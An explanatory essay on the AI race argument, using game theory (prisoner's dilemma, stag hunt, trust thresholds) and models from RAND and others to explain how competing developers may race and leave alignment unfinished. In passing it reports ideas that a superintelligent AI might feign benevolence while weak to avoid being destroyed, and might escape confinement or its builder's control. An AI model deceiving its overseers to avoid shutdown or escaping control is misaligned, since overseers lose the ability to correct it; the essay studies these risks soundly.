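# How a race between AI developers can leave alignment unsolved

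## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The AI race argument is that competition between AI developers could end in a catastrophe none of them wants. A developer here is a company or state that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of its day. In this scenario, each developer fears that a rival will overtake it, so each works at full speed and leaves the safety work unfinished, though all of them would have preferred a slower pace. The first system to arrive then destroys everyone, including its builder. If the argument is sound, good intentions inside one company cannot prevent the catastrophe, because slowing down alone only changes who causes it.

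The safety work in question is alignment: making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so that it stays safe even when it is more capable than they are. The argument has four premises:

1. A very capable AI system that is not aligned could destroy everyone, its builder included.
2. Alignment takes time that a developer could spend on getting there sooner.
3. Developers expect a great prize for arriving first and a great loss if a rival does.
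4. No developer can be sure that the others will hold back.

The conclusion is that every developer races, and nobody finishes the alignment work before the first such system is running. Racing means developing at full speed with less safety work. The alternative, restraint, means going slowly enough to finish that work.

### The case for each premise

An AI system could kill people without hating them. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people need scarce resources such as energy to survive, and that a superintelligent system with some other goal could use those resources for something else. They also thought that such a system might pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise destroy it before it could reach its goal. If so, a developer cannot tell whether the system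 is benevolent by building it and watching how it behaves.

In *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) reported and rejected the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge reasoned that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards will eventually find a way out. This thought experiment tells a reader little about any particular system, but the race argument requires only that the probability of disaster be high enough that the developers would all give up some speed to lower it.

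Shulman and Armstrong (2011), a short paper on AI arms races, describes a concrete conflict between speed and safety. A developer that gives its AI systems more computing power can run them faster than people think, or run a great many copies. Research then speeds up, but people can no longer supervise it in detail, and the systems need decision methods so general that their makers have trouble predicting and constraining them. Shulman and Armstrong thought it very probable that a careful, centralised effort with abundant time would avoid the danger. The race argument depends on that optimism, because competition decides the outcome only if alignment is feasible but takes longer than a race allows. If alignment were easy, a racing developer would finish it anyway, and if it were impossible, going slowly would only postpone the disaster.

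The prize Shulman and Armstrong had in mind was an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems can design their own successors. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so rivals have been years apart before, even though the Soviet Union had help from espionage and Britain had taken part in the American project. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might amount to many generations of technology, perhaps enough for the leader to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. A state that wanted such power, or didn't trust its rivals with it, would have a strong reason to press ahead.

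The danger of unaligned AI complicates this. A system that kills its builder brings no prize, so a developer has reason to race only if it thinks its own system has some chance of being safe. The worse it thinks a rival's victory would be, the smaller that chance needs to be. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the lead would tend to go to the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk or the most cavalier attitude to it.

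Developers also cannot easily check what their rivals are doing. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought in 2011 that AI research required only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both across whole countries. A state that secretly broke an agreement might also become too powerful for anyone to punish.

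### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with such situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it in terms of rational players whose interactions may produce an outcome that none of them intended. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a game in which two players choose at the same time can be shown as a grid. The rows are one player's options, the columns are the other's, and each square contains the payoffs.

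Take two farms, North and South, that draw on the same underground water. Each can pump moderately or heavily. The figures are yearly profits, with North's first.

| | South pumps moderately | South pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **North pumps moderately** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North pumps heavily** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what the other player does. If South pumps moderately, North earns 4 by pumping heavily and 3 by pumping moderately. If South pumps heavily, North earns 2 by pumping heavily and 1 by pumping moderately. Heavy pumping is North's best response either way, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for South. So both pump heavily and earn 2 each. That square is a Nash equilibrium because neither farm gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both would earn 3 if both pumped moderately. This is a coordination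 failure, a result that all the players like less than one they could have reached together.

Now suppose that heavy pumping by either farm draws salt into the water and costs both farms 2.

| | South pumps moderately | South pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **North pumps moderately** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **North pumps heavily** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If its neighbour holds back, a farm now does best to hold back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If its neighbour pumps heavily, it still does best to pump heavily, getting 0 instead of −1. Neither farm has a dominant strategy any more, and the game has two equilibria, a good one where both hold back and a bad one where both pump heavily. Two sensible farmers can still end up in the bad equilibrium if each expects the other to pump heavily.

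In the AI race, the players are developers, heavy pumping corresponds to racing, and the salt to the disaster that may follow when someone builds the first very capable system in a hurry. Shulman and Armstrong called this a collective action problem, since an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of being first would go to a few. It matters a good deal whether the real payoffs resemble the first grid, a prisoner's dilemma, or the second, a stag hunt. In the first, each farm gains by breaking a promise to hold back, while in the second each gains by keeping it, as long as it trusts its neighbour to do the same.

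### Destruction by accident

In this argument, mutual destruction means an accident that strikes the winner of the race as well as the losers. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, observed that hardly anyone would press a button they knew would cause a worldwide disaster. The people to worry about are those who confidently believe the button does something else. A developer makes this mistake if it switches on an unaligned system believing it is safe.

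Nuclear deterrence works because each side threatens to destroy an attacker, and fear of retaliation keeps both from attacking. In an AI race, nobody needs to make such a threat, and a developer's own fear of disaster does not protect it from a rival who fears disaster less.

A closer nuclear parallel comes from before the first bomb test, when scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations made this look extremely improbable, and a more formal study followed only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the record is little help in judging whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avert a larger risk of catastrophe, since the danger seemed so small that nobody had to make that choice.

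An aligned system that helps its owner impose a permanent tyranny would be a different kind of outcome, which Shulman and Armstrong treated as a danger in its own right. In the race argument, it is one of the losses that make a developer afraid of coming second.

### Where the argument came from

Vinge described the competitive half of the argument in a 1993 essay. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, progress would continue, because forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it less able than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the more dangerous ones. But he thought the arrival of superhuman machines was inevitable and hoped at most to influence the starting conditions. His argument does not include the idea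 that developers might solve the problem if they had more time.

When Yudkowsky drafted his chapter on AI risk in 2006, he knew of no major works on the subject to cite. Much of the race argument appeared two years later in the comments on his blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so a team that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to arrive first. Vladimir Nesov replied that nobody should want to get somewhere faster by a plan that they do not know will end well. Carl Shulman took a position between theirs. He wrote that "arms races are nasty", but that cutting precautions because a rival is more reckless is not wrong in itself if the better chance of beating that rival outweighs the added danger from one's own project.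 The reasoning goes wrong, he added, when people apply it with a bias.

Yudkowsky suspected such a bias and explained it psychologically in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In this account, researchers can picture the headline announcing someone else's success, and founders know they can run out of venture capital, but a mistake of their own that kills six billion people does not feel as real to them. Yudkowsky admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and that he had once argued the same way himself.

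Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered competition between governments. Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down and allow more time for safety. Critics answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such rules, and some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far the nuclear comparison holds. A year later Yudkowsky and colleagues, citing Shulman's paper, warned of an arms race that might go to "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". Shulman and Armstrong gave the fullest early statement of the argument in 2011. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into the first formal model, in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety.

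### Claims about technology and claims about belief

The argument claims that unaligned AI could destroy everyone and that alignment competes with speed for a developer's time. Both claims are about the technology, and researchers can test them, at least in part, by studying how AI systems behave and how much effort it takes to make them safer. It is unclear how sharp the line is between success and failure. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Tim Tyler objected to treating AI as a pass-or-fail exam and thought a range of better and worse outcomes more plausible. If Tyler is right, a little less care may lead to a somewhat worse world instead of the end of it, and the loss that all developers share is smaller than the argument assumes.

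Beliefs about the prize and about rivals' intentions have the same effect on developers whether they are true or false. Developers who expect a lasting advantage from arriving first will race for it even if no such advantage exists. A rival's private plan to hold back does not calm a competitor who doesn't know about it. Evidence on these points has to come from what developers say and do under pressure, and from experiments in which subjects must choose before they know what the other side has chosen.

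Beliefs about the danger also matter. Yudkowsky described researchers who race because they do not take seriously the possibility that they will make a fatal error. Better evidence of the risk might stop them, but it may not be enough to stop the players in the game-theoretic version, who can fully understand the risk and race anyway.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By mid-September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Legg, had signed it. They say each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that worries them.

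## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: what the payoffs decide

A race between two developers has four possible outcomes for each: it races alone, it holds back alone, both race, or both hold back. How the developers rank these outcomes determines which game they are in.

| Game | Each player's ranking, best first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | racing alone, joint restraint, joint racing, restraint alone | joint racing |
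| Stag hunt | joint restraint, racing alone, joint racing, restraint alone | joint restraint or joint racing |
| Deadlock | racing alone, joint racing, joint restraint, restraint alone | joint racing |
| Chicken | racing alone, joint restraint, restraint alone, joint racing | one races, the other holds back |
| Harmony | joint restraint, racing alone, restraint alone, joint racing | joint restraint |

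The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of each player's two best outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and second best when both cooperate. The stag hunt reverses that order, which is why the two farms had a reason to break a promise in the first game and to keep it in the second. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

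The race argument describes players who would all prefer a slower pace but all race anyway. That can happen in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a deadlock game, both players prefer a joint race to joint restraint, so racing doesn't leave them worse off than restraint would. In a harmony game, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does, so nobody races.

### RAND's one-shot model

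*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, derives both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from one simple model. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between restraint (developing AGI at a baseline pace) and racing (developing it faster, with less work on reducing risk).

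Exactly one country develops the technology first and receives A. The other still receives a smaller amount, B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the slower country wins with probability x, less than one half. If either country races, both suffer a shared loss c, which covers the risk of an AI that its makers cannot control, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and instability between great powers.

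When both hold back, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B, the average of the two prizes. Call this M. A country that races alone wins with probability 1 − x, so it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. That differs from M by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first part of this expression is the gain from racing alone:

h = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The amount h is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the gap between first and second prize. The country left behind loses h plus c.

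| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | M, M | M − h − c, M + h − c |
| **Country 1 races** | M + h − c, M − h − c | M − c, M − c |

If its rival holds back, a country gets M by holding back too and M + h − c by racing. If h is greater than c, it does better by racing, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than h, it does better by holding back, so both countries holding back becomes an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt.

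Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Then M is 6 and h is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Payoff from | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 7 | 5 |
| Joint restraint | 6 | 6 |
| Joint racing | 5 | 3 |
| Restraint alone | 3 | 1 |

When c = 1, each country would break a pact, because breaking it yields 7 and keeping it yields 6. When c = 3, each would keep the pact, because breaking it yields only 5. But joint racing is an equilibrium in both cases. A country that expects its rival to race gets 5 instead of 3 by racing when c = 1, and 3 instead of 1 when c = 3. The advantage is h both times, because the country bears c whether or not it races. Raising the shared cost from 1 to 3 therefore makes a pact stable but leaves joint racing as stable as before.

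So seeing developers race does not show which game they are in. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has long argued that going fast is not clearly in a developer's selfish interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) admitted that this is hard to get across when everyone is visibly going fast, and compared making the argument to pointing at champions hard at play and denying that this is a chess tournament. The RAND table shows how Grace could be right. Two countries with c = 3 may race at full speed even though each would stop if it expected the other to stop.

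In the model, h grows with the gap between the values of winning and coming second. If second place were worth 6 instead of 2, h would fall from 2 to 1. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. If the paper is right, A and B are closer together than advocates of racing suppose, and a smaller danger is enough to make restraint stable.

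### How probable doom has to be

The cost c combines how bad a disaster would be with how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ikaxas, 2026) treats the two separately. A philosophy teacher published the post on the forum LessWrong in August under the username Ikaxas.

Let W be the value of winning with an aligned system, D the value of doom, which is negative, and p the probability that the winner loses control of its system. Ikaxas assumes that the winner takes from the loser what it gains, so losing to an aligned system is worth −W. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. The other payoffs follow:

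- A developer that builds alone gets (1 − p)W − p|D|.
- A developer that holds back alone gets −(1 − p)W − p|D|.
- If both build, each is equally likely to win or lose. W and −W cancel, which leaves −p|D|.

Building alone is better than joint restraint only if (1 − p)W > p|D|, or equivalently, p < W/(W + |D|). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this threshold and a stag hunt, in which restraint can hold, when p is above it.

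If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1%. Ikaxas was answering Hunter Ash, who had written that the logic of deterrence fails for AGI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The crossover reaches 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

The value of losing to a rival does not appear in the formula, but it does matter in RAND's model, where a smaller B increases h. AGI always arrives in RAND's model, so two countries that hold back are still in a slow contest that one of them will lose, and either can cheat to avoid losing. In Ikaxas's model, nobody builds if both sides hold back, so neither loses. Fear of losing is then no reason to build when the rival is known to be holding back. It still affects the trust threshold, which is how likely the rival must be to hold back before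 holding back oneself is the better choice.

The game becomes a deadlock when losing the race is only mildly bad. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −2 and doom −90. If two developers both build an aligned system, each now expects 4 on average instead of 0. When the probability of doom is below about 4%, both would rather race than pause, and an agreement to slow down would leave both worse off by their own estimates. The game still becomes a stag hunt above 10%.

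The ratio of D to W is a matter of judgement, and readers of the post disputed it. One commenter pointed out that winning could mean using the resources of the reachable universe for one's own values, which might be as good as extinction is bad, and that fast progress could decide whether a particular leader dies of old age. Ikaxas replied that government officials mostly do not think about life extension but that the heads of AI companies may well do so. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports the same motive among people worried about AI, some of whom found it painful to imagine dying just before a utopia. Someone who thinks this way puts a high value on reaching that utopia soon, so they would prefer waiting only at a higher probability of doom.

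### When the rival is certain to race

In both models, a developer that is certain its rival will race should race too. Ikaxas's payoffs in this case are −p|D| for racing and −(1 − p)W − p|D| for holding back. The doom term, −p|D|, is the same in both, so it cannot affect the choice.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built a model around this cancellation in which players choose when to deploy AGI. Tan found a "suicide region" where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and a larger catastrophe widens that region. RAND's numbers can produce the same result. With c = 7, each country gets −1 if both race, but a country that holds back alone gets −3. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for companies. In its model, when the market is above a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has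 negative expected value for them.

Tan contrasted this with RAND's result, in which Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough shared cost can sustain restraint. RAND's model describes the choice before anyone has started racing, while Tan assumes that the race is under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. A large shared cost can keep a race from starting, on RAND's assumptions, but it cannot stop one that each side expects to continue.

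Tan states that the cancellation holds only if the probability of ruin is the same whether or not the second player waits. RAND's model meets this condition by assuming that one racing country is enough to bring the full cost c. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

Suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by 3 and two racers lower it by 6, with A, B and x as before. A country whose rival races gets 0 by racing and 1 by holding back, so it does better to hold back. It also does better to hold back if its rival does, since joint restraint gives it 6 and racing alone gives it 5. The game is now harmony. If the reductions are instead 1 for one racer and 4 for two, a country gets 7 by racing alone, 6 if both hold back, 3 by holding back alone and 2 if both race. The game is then chicken, in which each country wants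 to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. In general, holding back is the best reply to a racer when the danger added by a second racer is greater than h.

A second racer adds danger if the loser's system can also escape control. Ikaxas assumed that the first superintelligent system would defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's alignment would matter. In the comments, Ikaxas noted that without this assumption, the game could be Harmony across the whole upper range of doom probabilities.

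Restraint also reduces the danger if a careful developer still has some chance of winning. RAND's model subtracts c even when the careful country arrives first. If c applied only when a racer won, a country that held back would avoid it with probability x. With x = 0.25 and c = 10, restraint alone would be worth slightly more (−3.5) than joint racing (−4). A very high c can therefore make caution worthwhile against a reckless rival, provided the careful side can still win.

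A game in Grace's 2022 essay takes three of these forms in turn as doom becomes more likely. Each player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 from the other. If doom occurs, both lose 10. Grace worked out the case where any building brings a 50% chance of doom. A lone builder then expects −1 and its rival −10, while if both build, each expects −6, so each player wants to do whatever the other does. Varying the probability shows that the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither player should build whatever the other does, because the chance of avoiding defeat is too small to make up for the unit lost by building.

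Safety research can benefit rivals too. In a more detailed model, Grace considered a developer whose opponent puts everything into speed. The model gives unaligned AI only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Half of the developer's safety work carries over to the opponent, but investing fully in safety reduces the developer's chance of being first from 50% to zero. Full investment in safety is still the developer's best choice, because making the opponent half as safe as possible is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace thought these models flawed and chose the numbers to make a point, so they do not show that real developers are in this position, only that a rival's decision to race is not enough to prove that racing is wise.

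### A front runner and a laggard

The countries in the RAND model are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead gives one state a lead and examines when each state would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A safe victory is worth 1, and C measures how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale, so C = 3 means a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

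Depending on C and on the size of the lead, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Trust, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the front runner pauses and the laggard races.

The boundaries between these worlds can be calculated from the thresholds in the paper's appendix. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1 on the paper's scale), two equal states are in Preemption when C is below about 1.6, in Trust when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when C is higher.

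Now suppose the front runner has a lead that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If it pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The front runner may still prefer this to a joint race, because its pause reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front runner pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, the laggard also finds racing too dangerous, and both pause.

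Subversion departs from the usual race argument because the leader does not need to race. Reassuring the laggard would not help, since it already knows that the leader is pausing, and the pause gives it a chance to win. The laggard would change its choice only if it feared catastrophe more or expected less from winning.

In this model, restraint becomes easier when there is less to gain from racing. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the winner's payoff, the boundary between Preemption and Trust for equal states falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has a similar effect, because a state that races is less sure that its extra speed will let it win.

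Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of researchers. Among more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% thought disasters on the scale of extinction had at least a 10% chance of happening, while median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5%. These answers are a reason to take the risk seriously, but 15% is a choice within a wide range. The surveys also did not measure how much more dangerous AI becomes when states race, which is what the 15% represents in the model. The assumption that a pause is perfectly safe matters just as much. If alignment might fail even after a pause, pausing reduces the risk by less and the case for it is weaker.

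### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Advocates of racing usually start from the size of the prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind. He expected any arms control agreement to be unstable, because each side would have an incentive to break out of it and would fear that the other would do so. In RAND's terms, A is far above B and a slower country has almost no chance of winning, so h is too large for a modest c to outweigh.

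Ash made a different argument, based on how AGI differs from nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused to deter an attack. People who fear AGI think building it and "firing" it are the same act. A country that keeps its promise not to build AGI therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds an aligned system.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each country chooses whether to obstruct its rival. Cooperation would bring both the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A country can therefore be stuck in this dilemma even if it never neglects its own safety work.

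Much of this case shows only that the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival races, which is true in a stag hunt as well. Ash's secret builder is an example. So is the American Enterprise Institute's warning, which Roussel and colleagues quote, that a moratorium by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". To show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, an advocate has to show that a country would race even if it were sure that its rival had stopped. Aschenbrenner's claim that there is an incentive to break out is of that kind, and it holds if the prize is large enough compared with the expected harm from a disaster. The fear that others will break out is compatible with both games.

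Some people may use "prisoner's dilemma" loosely. One reader, replying to Ikaxas's *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*, suggested that they might just mean that the best choice depends on what others do. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, racing is the best choice whatever others do.

### The case for a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turned the advocates' assumptions against them. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Three dangers then follow:

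1. A rival that sees such a project coming has a reason to attack it before it is finished, perhaps with cyber operations or conventional strikes on data centres.
2. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would threaten its own builder if it escaped control. The rapid progress that makes the advantage decisive also makes control hardest.
3. Whoever controlled the system would have power over their own country as well, which endangers the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

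Katzke and Futerman concluded that each state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it alone, because even the winner must survive all the risks of the race. They called this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both build, and, if only one builds, 2 for that state and 0 for the other.

They also showed how such a state could decide to build. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of its system if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will build, because the risk of losing control is smaller. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back. Someone who considers extinction far worse than defeat would choose differently.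 The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending mankind.

Of the three dangers, war and loss of control harm both states, like RAND's shared cost. The loss of democracy makes victory worth less to the winning country's citizens, but maybe not to the few people who would hold the new power, and they might also be the people who decide. The argument also assumes that states want survival, not supremacy. A government that wants to dominate others may still prefer to build alone.

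Roussel and colleagues list Young with Katzke and Futerman as supporters of the trust dilemma, but Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) supports that view only in part. Young wrote that without intervention the race "may become a prisoner's dilemma", and proposed to prevent this by changing the payoffs. Developers in a consortium would share their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and any developer that broke the rules would lose access. Membership would become more valuable as more developers joined. Young's payoff formula includes economic benefits, security and costs, but has no term for an AI catastrophe. Cooperation under this proposal comes from the value of shared knowledge and the threat of exclusion, so the paper gives no direct support to the view that fear of doom already makes restraint stable.

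In a 2022 essay, Grace questions how much coordination would be needed. If AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for whoever builds it, people need only accurate information to avoid building it, just as almost everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty. This applies to the harmony game, where the danger is near certain, and Grace recognises that few people are so pessimistic. For intermediate levels of danger, Grace argues that norms, local regulation and social pressure can lead many people to make the same choice without a worldwide agreement.

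### Real and perceived payoffs

Each developer acts on its own estimate of the danger, which can be wrong or differ from its rivals' estimates. In RAND's model, both countries see the same benefits and risks. Abraham and colleagues note that countries with different perceptions would expect different payoffs and might choose differently.

Suppose two developers both value winning at 10 and doom at −90. Ikaxas's formula then puts the crossover at a 10% probability of doom. If one developer estimates that probability at 2% and the other at 20%, they fall on opposite sides of the crossover even though they agree on the payoffs.

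| Expected payoff from | Developer who thinks doom 2% likely | Developer who thinks doom 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 8 | −10 |
| Joint restraint | 0 | 0 |
| Joint racing | −1.8 | −18 |
| Restraint alone | −11.6 | −26 |

The optimist is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would gladly keep a pact, but knows that the optimist would not, so it races too, because racing gives it −18 and stopping alone gives it −26. If the pessimist's estimate is accurate, each has an expected loss of 18 when both could have had 0. No promise or inspection by the pessimist can help, since the optimist would race even against a rival that had verifiably stopped. The optimist's estimate would have to rise above 10% before it would keep a pact.

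Ikaxas argued that many leaders are already worried enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk "definitely non-zero". If leaders consider doom nine times as bad as victory is good, 10% is exactly at the crossover, so the conclusion depends on them considering doom even worse than that. Their public statements about probability do not show how they weigh the two outcomes.

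Roussel and colleagues thought the perceived cost of losing control was rising. They cited the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that governments then founded. These events are good evidence that more people in power take the warning seriously, but weaker evidence about the payoffs, because a government can fund a safety institute and still value supremacy more than it fears disaster. Roussel and colleagues judged that competition still dominates and that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium.

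## How distrust alone can make every developer race

In a stag hunt, two developers can both prefer joint restraint to every other outcome and still race because each doubts that the other will hold back. The amount of doubt needed to start a race depends on the payoffs and on what each developer believes about the other's doubts.

### The trust threshold

Abraham and colleagues' payoffs determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before restraint gives it the higher expected payoff, though their paper does not calculate this threshold. Let q be the probability one country assigns to the other holding back. As before, M is the expected payoff from joint restraint, h is the gain from racing alone, and c is the shared cost.

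- Restraint yields M with probability q and M − h − c with probability 1 − q. The average is M − (1 − q)(h + c).
- Racing yields M + h − c with probability q and M − c with probability 1 − q. The average is M + qh − c.

The first average exceeds the second by qc − h, so holding back is better on average only if q is greater than h/c, the trust threshold. A country that holds back gives up h whatever its rival does, but it avoids c only if its rival holds back too.

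| Shared cost c (with h = 2) | How probable the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200%, so no amount of trust is enough |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 20% |

A threshold above 100% means the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with c = 3, a country that is 60% sure its rival will hold back expects 4 from holding back and 4.2 from racing, so it races. If its rival is equally unsure, both race and get 3, although each would have got 6, its best possible outcome, if both had held back.

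The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a similar threshold. If winning is worth 10 and doom is worth −90, a developer that puts the probability of doom at 20% should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If it puts the probability of doom at 10%, it should hold back only if it is certain its rival will too.

In RAND's model, h is both what a country gains by racing alone and what it loses by being left behind, so the formula combines greed and fear. They can be separated by letting t be the gain from racing alone and v the loss from being the only one to hold back, with c as before. The threshold becomes v/(v + c − t), which is h/c when t and v both equal h. If t is zero, so that greed plays no part, a country with v = 2 and c = 3 still needs to be 40% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. Reducing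 fear works better than reducing greed in this example, since the threshold falls to 33% with t = 2 and v = 0.5.

Having more rivals makes restraint harder. If one racer is enough to cause the full harm, a developer's restraint prevents it only if all the others hold back too. Suppose a developer faces four rivals that decide independently, and it still loses 2 by holding back. With c = 3, it needs to be 67% sure that all four will hold back, or about 90% sure of each.

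### Fear of the other side's fear

A developer's estimate of q depends partly on what it thinks its rival expects. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in connection with nuclear war, first in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. A temptation to shoot that is too weak on its own to move either man might grow as each considers the other's fear.

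Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to two rational players. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both sides know that chance. If it is 20% for each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is above 50% for either side, both attack at once. When both chances are below 50%, fear of the other's fear adds no reason to attack, because each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack, and that the other can see the same about it.

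Schelling got a spiral only when he let the probability of attack rise with fear. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar more nervous. Even a calm government can become more likely to attack in a similar way. If it expects an attack, it may set its warning system to react to weaker evidence. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch its own in response to a false alarm. This gives its enemy more to fear, and the enemy may adjust its own system in the same way. AI developers would be in this position if each became more willing to believe rumours that the other had secretly sped up.

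Distrust also grows because defensive and aggressive preparations can look alike. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain, which needed a large navy to protect its shipping but could use the same navy to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Similarly, a developer that buys more computing power to keep up with its rivals also gains the means to pull ahead of them.

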